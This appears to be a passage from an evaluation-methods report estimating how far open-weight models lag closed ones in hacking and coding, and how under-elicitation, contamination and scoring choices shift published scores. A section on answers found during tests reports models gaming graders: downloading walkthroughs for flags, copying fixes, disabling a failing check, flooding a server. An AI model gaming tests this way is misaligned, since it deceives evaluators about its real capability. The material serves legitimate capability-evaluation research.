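| From 32% to 42% on equally difficult tasks | 75 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| From 32% to 60% on equally difficult tasks | 200 | 3.5 | 6 |
| 10 percentage points on all three agent benchmarks | about 100 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 7 on PortBench and hacking, 1 on SWE-bench Verified | about 55 | 1 | 1.7 |

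The last row is closest to the measured effects of scaffolds on V4, which gained 6 to 8 percentage points when rebuilding programs and almost nothing when fixing bugs. The row's 7-point gain for hacking is a guess. V4 would need to gain about 19 points on every agent test, with no gain for Opus 4.6, to catch up through those tests alone. Under-testing could therefore account for a month or two of the lag, but probably not for most of the six months between the two estimates.

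These conversions apply to overall capability. A lag in hacking alone would change more, because the other domains wouldn't dilute the gain.

### Which models a common setup holds back

V4's lag is measured against GPT-5, an older closed model, so whether the lag would change depends on how much GPT-5 would have gained from the same improvement. If both models' odds doubled, V4 would still match GPT-5 and the lag would stay at eight months.

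Some testing faults are more likely to affect open models. Only open models depend on a tester or hosting company to serve the weights correctly, and CAISI's check of this for V4 used a test without tools. UK AISI suspects that its own setup slightly underestimated open models. In Liu and Han's tests on hard bugs, Opus 5.5 scored almost the same in every scaffold, while the scores of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model, varied by up to 14 points.

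Closed models can also score lower in a generic scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 36 points higher on CORE-Bench in Claude Code than in the benchmark team's scaffold. CAISI used neither Claude Code nor Codex, so the closed models it tested also ran outside the products their developers had built for them.

CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified are low for closed models as well as open ones, so it is hard to tell which group's scores under-testing lowers more. In CAISI's December 2025 results, GPT-5 led Kimi K2 Thinking by 63.0% to 56.2%. That lead would disappear if the setup had lowered Kimi's score by seven points more than GPT-5's. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved scores by up to 15% for Kimi and 11% for GPT-5, so a seven-point difference is possible but fairly high.

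OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss scored 49.5% on the hacking test Cybench, ahead of Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.1, which each scored 40.0%. But on the bug-fixing test SWE-bench Verified, it scored only 42.6%, at least 12 points below both. It may simply be worse at fixing bugs, but the unusual pattern is a good reason for a tester to look for a fault in the tool calls.

A larger budget might help V4 more than GPT-5. According to UK AISI, closed models from before November 2025, including GPT-5, tended to stop improving early in a run. If V4 can use extra tokens as well as newer models can, it would pull ahead of GPT-5 and its lag would shrink. V4 still matched Opus 4.5 in UK AISI's test at 50 million tokens, but that doesn't settle the question because Opus 4.5 is newer than GPT-5.

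Equal token budgets also don't account for differences in price. On tasks that both models solved, CAISI found that V4 cost between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model with a similar capability score. According to UK AISI's figures, Opus 4.5 costs about 45 times as much as V4. Setting the same spending limit for each model would therefore help V4 a lot against Opus 4.5 and much less against GPT-5.4 mini.

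Safeguards also affect the comparison. In July, CAISI tested closed models with their system-level safeguards off, as UK AISI and CAISI did in the Kimi K3 assessment. This is the right way to measure the gap between the models, but the public can't use the closed models in that form. A criminal can use all of GLM-5.2's capabilities, while a filter may block a request to the public version of GPT-5.5. Open models are therefore closer to closed ones in capabilities that an attacker can easily obtain than the published lag implies.

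### How much depends on the choice of benchmark

UK AISI estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking, down from a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. V4 trailed by five months on the narrow tasks and by at least seven on The Last Ones, a simulated network. The longer lag is weaker evidence, because UK AISI has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks.

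CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in hacking ability, a four-month lag, and UK AISI found the same on its narrow tasks. The two institutes used different tasks and budgets, so the result probably doesn't depend much on either setup. For overall capability, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, a six-month lag.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) also found that GLM-5.2 took six months to overtake GPT-5.2. They used different benchmarks, covering command-line work, web research, banking tasks and programming. They ran most of the tests themselves, with the settings developers recommend.

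Other measures give shorter lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks. The pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, compares that index with Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI resembles CAISI's score but also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a hacking-specific version of the ECI.

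| Source | Open model | Basis | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | 8 |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow hacking tasks | 5 |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall capability | 6 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks; simulated network | 4; almost 7 |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |
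| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | ECI | 4.4–5.3 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | ECI for hacking | 6–7 |

For V4, the choice of benchmarks changes the lag by almost six months, much more than a better scaffold probably would. scaling01 says that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and considers the index a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general ability. If so, the short lags on that index could be accurate for someone who mainly wants help with routine programming.

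Developers' own results are even more selective. Moonshot AI published results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. Vision and agent tests made up 24 of the 35, and scaling01 found none on hacking or long documents. On FrontierMath, Kimi K3 still scored lower than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older.

Even on a single index, open models with similar scores can have different measured lags, because the top closed score rises in jumps. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.1 a score of 149.9 and Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, both in April 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 that November. Measured as the time since one of those closed models first matched or beat the open model's score, the lag was eight months for GLM-5.1 and five for Kimi K2.6, even though the 1.7-point difference between the open models is well within the margin of error.

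Kimi K3's lag behind closed models is similarly uncertain. Scaling01 estimated 4.4 to 5.3 months by comparing K3 with the closed models just above and below it, but 6.1 months by comparing trend lines. The 90% interval for K3's preliminary ECI score ran from 153.9 to 158.2, which is roughly the distance from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's figures. The lag could therefore be about three to seven months, before accounting for elicitation. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months across all leading open models since January 2026. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a range of four to eight months, based on outside data.

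All these figures measure how long ago closed models had the ability that open models have now. A security team preparing for an attack needs to know how long open models will take to match today's best closed models. Scaling01 estimated that the trend for Chinese models would reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced that model. That is almost twice the lag measured backwards from the same trend lines, because Mythos Preview was well above the earlier trend.

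In hacking, open models have caught up sooner so far. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four months after Claude Mythos 5, the closed model it matched, and its weights followed a month later. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July. But defenders have less time than a steady gap might suggest, because the abilities that become openly available are more dangerous each time.

### Practice on public tasks

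Some errors make scores too high, which can hide the effect of under-testing. A model may have seen a public benchmark's tasks and answers during training (contamination). A developer can also train a model on many similar tasks without copying any of them, which Cloutier and colleagues think is easy to do for public benchmarks. The resulting skill is real but may not extend to other kinds of work.

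V4 scored 74% on the public SWE-bench Verified and 44% on the private PortBench. Several closed models show the same pattern, so V4's drop is less suspicious than it first looks. The last column divides each model's odds on SWE-bench Verified by its odds on PortBench, treating both percentages as success rates. A higher number means the model did relatively worse on the private test.

| Model | Weights | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench | Ratio of odds |
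|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 81% | 78% | 1.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 90% | 80% | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 79% | 60% | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 74% | 44% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Closed | 73% | 41% | 3.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 75% | 42% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 87% | 61% | 4.4 |

Opus 4.8 has the highest ratio, slightly above GLM-5.2, and GPT-5.4 mini is close to V4. Contamination could affect all of them, or PortBench could require skills that fixing a single bug doesn't. The scores are consistent with either explanation, so they don't prove that DeepSeek trained on the test.

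V4's 74% score is still a poor guide to how well it would handle unfamiliar software work. Its gap to GPT-5.5 on PortBench is better evidence, because memorised answers can't explain it. Z.ai's claims for GLM-5.2 have the same weakness as V4's 74% score. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

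Contamination also makes the lag look shorter, the opposite of under-testing's effect. If V4's SWE-bench Verified score were ten percentage points too high and the closed models' scores were accurate, correcting it would lower V4's capability score by about 25 points and add roughly half a month to its lag. The effect is small because SWE-bench Verified carries half the weight in one of five domains. It would be larger on an index made up mostly of public coding tests.

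### Answers found during a test

An agent can also find the answer while it works on a task, even if the model never saw it in training. Hamin and Edelman call this "solution contamination". They use "grader gaming" for attempts that satisfy the automatic scoring without doing the intended work.

CAISI's breakdown by model shows that successful cheating in its older tests mostly benefited closed models. On Cybench, the review found three cases of GPT-5 and one of o3 solving a challenge using an online walkthrough. In one case, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough and searched it for the letters that begin the hidden flag. The review found no such success for DeepSeek's R1 models or Alibaba's open QwQ.

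Some closed models got around the intended task. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice copied from a newer version of the code that already contained the fix, and o4-mini passed five of the 498 tasks by gaming the tests, once by disabling the check that was failing. On CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, where an agent has to exploit a known vulnerability, GPT-4o flooded a server with random data until the server stopped responding. Opus 4, o3, o4-mini and o1 also found ways around the intended vulnerability.

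Removing these successes would slightly narrow the gap between open and closed models. Even if GPT-5 had attempted each of Cybench's 40 challenges only once, removing three successes would lower its score by 7.5 percentage points. It led Kimi K2 Thinking by 33.5 points on that benchmark, so most of the lead would remain. CAISI warns that its search may have missed some cases, and the number of attempts differed between models.

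The open models in that review date from 2025, and newer ones are better at finding answers. Liu and Han's DeepSeek and Qwen agents, for example, downloaded published repairs. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 cheated in tests by Irregular. CAISI had ranked it in September as the most cyber-capable open model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). If open agents now cheat at least as often as closed ones, unchecked scores could make the lag look too short. Testers have to read the trajectories of both open and closed agents before comparing their scores.

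### Simulated networks without defenders

The lack of defenders on The Last Ones made the attack easier for every model, so the finding that Kimi K3 performed worse than the best closed models under those conditions is still valid. The finding that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks is also still valid, but it never covered well-protected companies.

Defenders could still change the comparison between open and closed models, because a model that often makes mistakes and tries again would lose more from alarms than one that usually gets each step right. Irregular thinks the strongest closed models lead mainly in reliability over long attacks and less in basic security knowledge. If so, the gap on an undefended network could be smaller than the gap in a real attack.

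UK AISI's December tests provide a partial check, because they used better-protected networks. On those networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro lagged Claude Mythos 5 by four months, which was no longer than the lags UK AISI had measured in July. But both models failed on the hardest range, so the tests provide little evidence about which would do better against the best-defended targets.

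## Estimating the headroom above a published result

Readers can turn a published score into a rough range in five steps, using the measured effects of serving, tokens, scaffolds, retries and retraining.

1. Check that the setup worked. The best evidence is that the tester matched another group's score on a task with tools, or read the trajectories and found no broken calls. If something was broken, the tester has to repair it and run the test again, because nobody can guess how many points a faulty parser cost.
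2. Find out whether success was still rising when the token budget ran out. If it was, allow for a larger budget.
3. Allow for a better scaffold, using results from similar work. Gains on long, open-ended tasks are a poor guide to short repairs.
4. Allow for retries, but only where an attacker could tell that an attempt had worked and a failure wouldn't spoil the next one.
5. Allow for retraining if the weights are open.

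Steps 2 to 5 each turn some failures into successes. If a model starts with a score of *p*, and each step rescues a share *r* of the failures that remain, the final score is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)(1 − r₄)(1 − r₅)

Suppose a model scores 40%. If a better scaffold lets it solve a quarter of the tasks it failed, the score rises to 55%. If retries then let it solve a fifth of the remaining failures, the score rises to 64%.

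### Why the gains don't add up

In the table below, a model solves four of ten tasks in the published setup. Using a better scaffold raises the score by 10 points, and so does replacing the model with either of two retrained copies, A or B.

| Task | Published setup | Better scaffold | Copy A, old scaffold | Copy B, old scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Solved | Solved | Solved | Solved |
| 5 | Failed | Solved | Solved | Failed |
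| 6 | Failed | Failed | Failed | Solved |
| 7–10 | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Score | 40% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Score with the better scaffold | 50% | – | 50% | 60% |

Copy A solves the same additional task as the scaffold, so the two 10-point gains add only 10 points together. Copy B solves a different task, so together they add 20. The combined gain could exceed 20 points if task 7 needed both changes. Tasks 8 to 10 might require a technique the model doesn't have, in which case no scaffold or number of retries would help.

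Real results on CyberGym show the same overlap. The benchmark contains 1,507 known vulnerabilities, and the agent has to write an input that crashes the faulty program. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports 77.2% for GLM-5.2 and 84.5% for GLM-5.3, which has the same base model but different later training. The security company NSFOCUS reached 93.6% with GLM-5.2 and 95.0% with GLM-5.3 in its own scaffold.

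Retraining alone therefore gained 7.3 points and the scaffold alone gained 16.4. Adding both gains to 77.2% would give an impossible 100.9%. The scaffold rescued 72% of GLM-5.2's failures and retraining rescued 32%, from which the rescue formula predicts a much better combined estimate of 95.7%.

The formula can still overestimate the headroom, because it assumes that two fixes overlap no more than they would by chance. *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (Tencent, 2026) reports a score of 84.0% for GLM-5.1 in Atuin, a scaffold with several cooperating agents, compared with the 68.7% that Z.ai had reported for the model in Claude Code. By the formula, switching to GLM-5.2 should have raised Atuin's score to about 88%, but Tencent measured only 84.8%, so the newer model's gains were mostly on tasks that GLM-5.1 could already solve in Atuin.

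All these CyberGym figures come from companies that tested their own products under slightly different rules. Tencent also had to correct its protocol because its agents had been getting feedback from the patched version of each program.

### GLM-5.2's 39.3%

CAISI's score of 39.3% for GLM-5.2 on CTF-Archive-Diamond is a good worked example because relevant measurements exist for this model and its relatives. CAISI's setup probably worked. UK AISI used different hosts and tasks and also found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, and a serious fault in CAISI's tool calls would probably have prevented that agreement.

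The table gives the share of remaining failures that each later step might turn into successes, and names the models each figure is based on. CAISI published only one score at one budget, so every figure comes from another benchmark.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger token budget | 1% (this model) | 6% (closed models) | 11% (closed models) |
| Better scaffold | 0% (other open models) | 13% (other open models) | 33% (this model) |
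| Five attempts | 14% (other open models) | 20% (other open models) | 26% (other open models) |
| Retraining | 0% (other open models) | 10% (this model) | 32% (this model) |
| Estimated score | 48% | 64% | 82% |

The low figure for tokens comes from ExploitGym, where an agent has to build a working exploit from a known vulnerability. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.2 solved 29 of 869 tasks in two hours and 39 in six. Its success rate was still rising, but with the extra time it solved only about 1% of the tasks it had failed in two hours. Kimi K3 improved far more, from 36 to 70.

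Using the other two token figures requires converting CAISI's budget of 1 million weighted tokens into ordinary tokens. It equals roughly 26 to 38 million, depending on how much the model writes per turn. UK AISI found that going from 10 to 50 million tokens added about 8 percentage points for closed models, or 3.4 per doubling. One further doubling would turn 6% of GLM-5.2's failures into successes, and two would turn 11%.

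The low and middle scaffold figures come from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which gained almost nothing from a fuller scaffold when fixing bugs and 7.3 points when rebuilding programs. The high figure comes from Tencent's result with GLM-5.2. NSFOCUS's larger gain would raise the high estimate to 92%, but its scaffold may be too specialised for capture-the-flag challenges, where making a program crash is only the first step.

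The figures for five attempts come from GLM-5 and GLM-4.7 on SWE-rebench's coding problems. Retries are realistic in capture-the-flag tasks because hackers can usually recognise a flag when they find one.

The low figure for retraining comes from OpenAI's attempt to train gpt-oss for hacking, which brought no clear gain. The other figures compare GLM-5.3 with GLM-5.2. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, including about 10% of the tasks GLM-5.2 had failed. On CyberGym, it solved 32% of the tasks GLM-5.2 had failed. Z.ai describes these setups in detail only for GLM-5.3, so some of the difference may not come from training.

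In the middle case, the score rises from 39.3% to 43%, 50%, 60% and then 64%. Adding the four gains in the high column would give 101%.

The range could be lower if the model lacks skills that some tasks need. The basic formula assumes that a later step might fix any failure. If a share *h* of the failures is out of reach, the steps can work only on the rest, where each *r* becomes *r* / (1 − *h*). If *h* is one half, the three estimates become 48%, 60% and 68%. Retraining might teach the model some of the techniques it lacks, so the true limit could be higher.

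Sampling error matters less, since CAISI's margin of 2.9 points moves the low estimate by about 2.5 points and the high one by less than 1. An inflated starting score would be a more serious problem. The challenges are public, and CAISI's report does not mention checking whether the agent looked up any flags.

The middle estimate is close to the 65.6% that Claude Mythos Preview scored in CAISI's basic setup. Mythos Preview would presumably also score higher in a better setup, so the two models aren't necessarily equal.

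### Near a danger threshold

To illustrate how the range would be used, suppose an institute wanted extra precautions for any open model that could solve half of these challenges. CAISI has set no such threshold. GLM-5.2's published score is more than ten points below the threshold, but the low estimate is barely below it and the middle and high estimates are well above it. The published score therefore isn't enough to conclude that the model doesn't need the precautions.

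Evaluators could much more easily conclude that a model that scored 5% would stay below the threshold with better elicitation. Such a model probably has fewer near misses than GLM-5.2, so applying GLM-5.2's rescue rates would overestimate the score it could reach. Multiplying its odds of success is more realistic. Going from 39.3% to 82% multiplies the odds by seven, and the same factor would raise 5% to about 27%, still far below the threshold.

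An institute could therefore test the weaker model lightly and spend more effort on GLM-5.2. It could also afford to measure the effect of retries instead of guessing it. At UK AISI's estimated price of $46 per 100 million tokens, one pass through all 285 challenges would cost about $5,000 if every attempt used CAISI's full budget. Five passes would cost at most $25,000.

A score of zero needs different treatment, because any multiple of zero is still zero. GLM-5.2 solved none of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. GLM-5.3 later completed 3 of 13 at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). GLM-5.2's results on shorter tasks had given some warning of this improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that it solved three that required several steps of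 exploitation and a change of plan after its initial approach failed. A tester who sees a zero should therefore check how far the attempts got before deciding that the model is far from success.

### What changed on ExploitBench

A score can change even when no one is deliberately trying to improve it. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score rose from 21.4% in CAISI's first report to 24% in the joint assessment (24.4% in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). Published details narrow down the possible causes of the increase.

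Chance is a possible explanation, but not the most likely one. CAISI's margin of 0.9 points is what the usual formula gives for 1,968 opportunities to capture a flag (41 tasks with 16 flags each, run three times). The same calculation reproduces its margins for three closed models. If that is how CAISI ran the test, a second evaluation of the same size would differ by 3 points or more only about one time in fifty. But agents tend to capture flags on the same task together, so the real variation between evaluations could be larger.

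A different way of combining the three runs could explain the rise without any new testing. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's public leaderboard as averaging over all trials. Z.ai credits the model, on each task, with every capability it reached in any of three "revisions", which appear to be repeated runs. Pooling runs this way cannot give a lower score than averaging them. If CAISI averaged the runs in its first report and the institutes pooled them in the second, both scores could come from the same logs.

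Another candidate is nudging, which means prompting a model to keep working and warning it when turns are running out. CAISI used nudging for the first report, but the joint assessment doesn't mention it. Lee and Brumley (2026) found in *ExploitBench* that coaching during a run could help or hurt, depending on the model.

CAISI probably didn't regard 21.4% as a mistake. Its report is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so CAISI was still editing it six days before the joint assessment and didn't change the score. Z.ai's model card doesn't settle the matter either, because its scores of 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 32.2% for Kimi K3 match the institutes' figures exactly, and Z.ai probably copied them.

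The cause is therefore unconfirmed, though pooled scoring is the simplest explanation. If a threshold had been set at 23%, the same model would have scored above it in one report and below it in the other.

### Margins, forecasts and retests

A much larger rise came in August, when Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3. Not all of the 30-point increase can be credited to retraining, because Z.ai ran the new model in Claude Code and pooled its runs. But Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

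Adding a fixed safety margin of ten points to CAISI's 21.4% gives 31.4%, which is enough to cover the joint assessment's figure but not GLM-5.3's. Covering both would take a margin of 33 points, which would put many harmless models over the threshold. Fixed margins are still useful when a decision is urgent, because they take little work to apply and treat every developer the same. Expressing them as a multiple of the odds works better than adding points, since it never produces a score above 100%.

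Forecasts can account for recent progress, but the available ones have underestimated its speed. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. Four months later, Fasano and colleagues, also at Anthropic, wrote that such models had arrived, citing GLM-5.3 as an example. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, and has a reason to stress that model's danger, but the independent tests also showed a large jump.

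Z.ai was surprised too, although it had better information than any outsider. Its model card says that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had deliberately let the model practise hacking tasks, so a developer can evidently aim for an improvement and still misjudge its size.

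Scheduled retests measure the headroom instead of predicting it, but the result may come too late to affect the release. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks after announcing the model, half the time METR hoped a small team would need for its full elicitation procedure. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights became public, though defenders could still use it to set priorities.

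A new scaffold that does well on other models, or a retrained copy that many people download, is a better reason to retest than a fixed schedule alone. GLM-5.3's download page already lists three fine-tuned versions and 37 quantised ones. Each retest should also include a run with the original setup unchanged. Otherwise the new score will be hard to compare with the old one, as with GLM-5.2's two ExploitBench scores.

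Before a release, when there is little time, an institute can use a wide margin and adjust it with forecasts. After the release, it can run retests to check whether the margin was wide enough.

### What official guidance asks for

American guidance on these questions is voluntary, and much of it is in draft. CAISI took comments until 31 March 2026 on NIST AI 800-2, its draft on automated benchmarks. The draft covers agents as well as language models and aims to make evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible. The two ExploitBench reports fall short of its aim of transparency because a reader can't tell why their results differ.

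According to ExecutiveGov, a companion publication, NIST AI 800-3, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and the two need different calculations. On ExploitBench, for example, running the same 41 tasks three times gives a more precise score for those tasks but adds no new vulnerabilities, so CAISI's margin of 0.9 points is probably too small for a claim about browser exploits in general. Neither calculation accounts for the error from a weak scaffold or a small budget.

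The US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, published two drafts of guidelines for managing misuse risk. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about evaluating uplift, the extra ability people gain from AI help. Uplift studies measure something different from agent tests. A model that fails alone might still help someone succeed, because that person can correct its mistakes or choose among its attempts.

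The European Union's rules are more specific about elicitation. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies to developers that sign it. Appendix 3.2, as summarised in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), requires signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise under-elicitation. The methods must also match what potential misusers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. The examples include changes to computing time, scaffolding, tools, prompts and fine-tuning, which cover most of the steps in the GLM-5.2 estimate.

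Matching the abilities of misusers is a demanding standard for evaluating open-weight models, because anyone with enough money and skill can retrain the weights. A developer that tested only the released version would have little basis for claiming to have met it. The standard also rises over time, so a scaffold that met it in July may fall short by December.

Developers can also satisfy the EU's law in other ways, and the European Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also requires outside evaluators, with two exemptions. One covers developers that can't find a qualified evaluator. The other covers a model judged "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, based partly on benchmark performance. If weak elicitation lowered the new model's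 scores, it could look similar to a safer model and avoid the outside evaluation that might have exposed the error.

### The price of maximum effort

Computing costs are a modest obstacle for GLM-5.2, but staff time is harder to find. Somebody has to read the failed attempts, write a second scaffold and repeat the work for each new model. An institute that did this for every release would publish late and test fewer models.

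Unequal effort also makes comparisons between models unfair. The institute can avoid this by publishing a score from a common setup for every model and using those scores for comparison. For models near a threshold, it can publish a second score from the strongest setup it can build.

In a useful design, Lee and Brumley ran models on the same 41 ExploitBench tasks in a plain setup, with coaching, and in the developer's own command-line agent. None of the eight publicly available models achieved arbitrary code execution in the plain setup, but when run in OpenAI's agent, GPT-5.5 did so on one vulnerability. A tester who ran only the plain setup would have reported that no public model could do it.

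McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting capability at many compute budgets instead of one. For an agent test, this can take little extra compute, because the results at smaller budgets come from the same long attempts. The same report could give the number of attempts and the share that ran out of tokens.

If an institute publishes its strongest scaffold, criminals could immediately use it to make open models better at hacking, and nobody can recall those models' weights. But if the institute keeps the scaffold secret, outsiders can't check whether the gain it produced was real or came from tuning on the test tasks.

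Lee and Brumley published their code, test environments and the transcripts from public models, which is reasonable for a benchmark of patched vulnerabilities with a fairly simple setup. For a powerful attack scaffold, an institute could publish the budget, the number of attempts and the gain over the common setup, but share the scaffold itself only with other government testers. Those testers could rerun the scaffold on new tasks and publish whether the gain held up. UK AISI and CAISI already test models together, so they could start with GLM-5.2, whose weights both have run.
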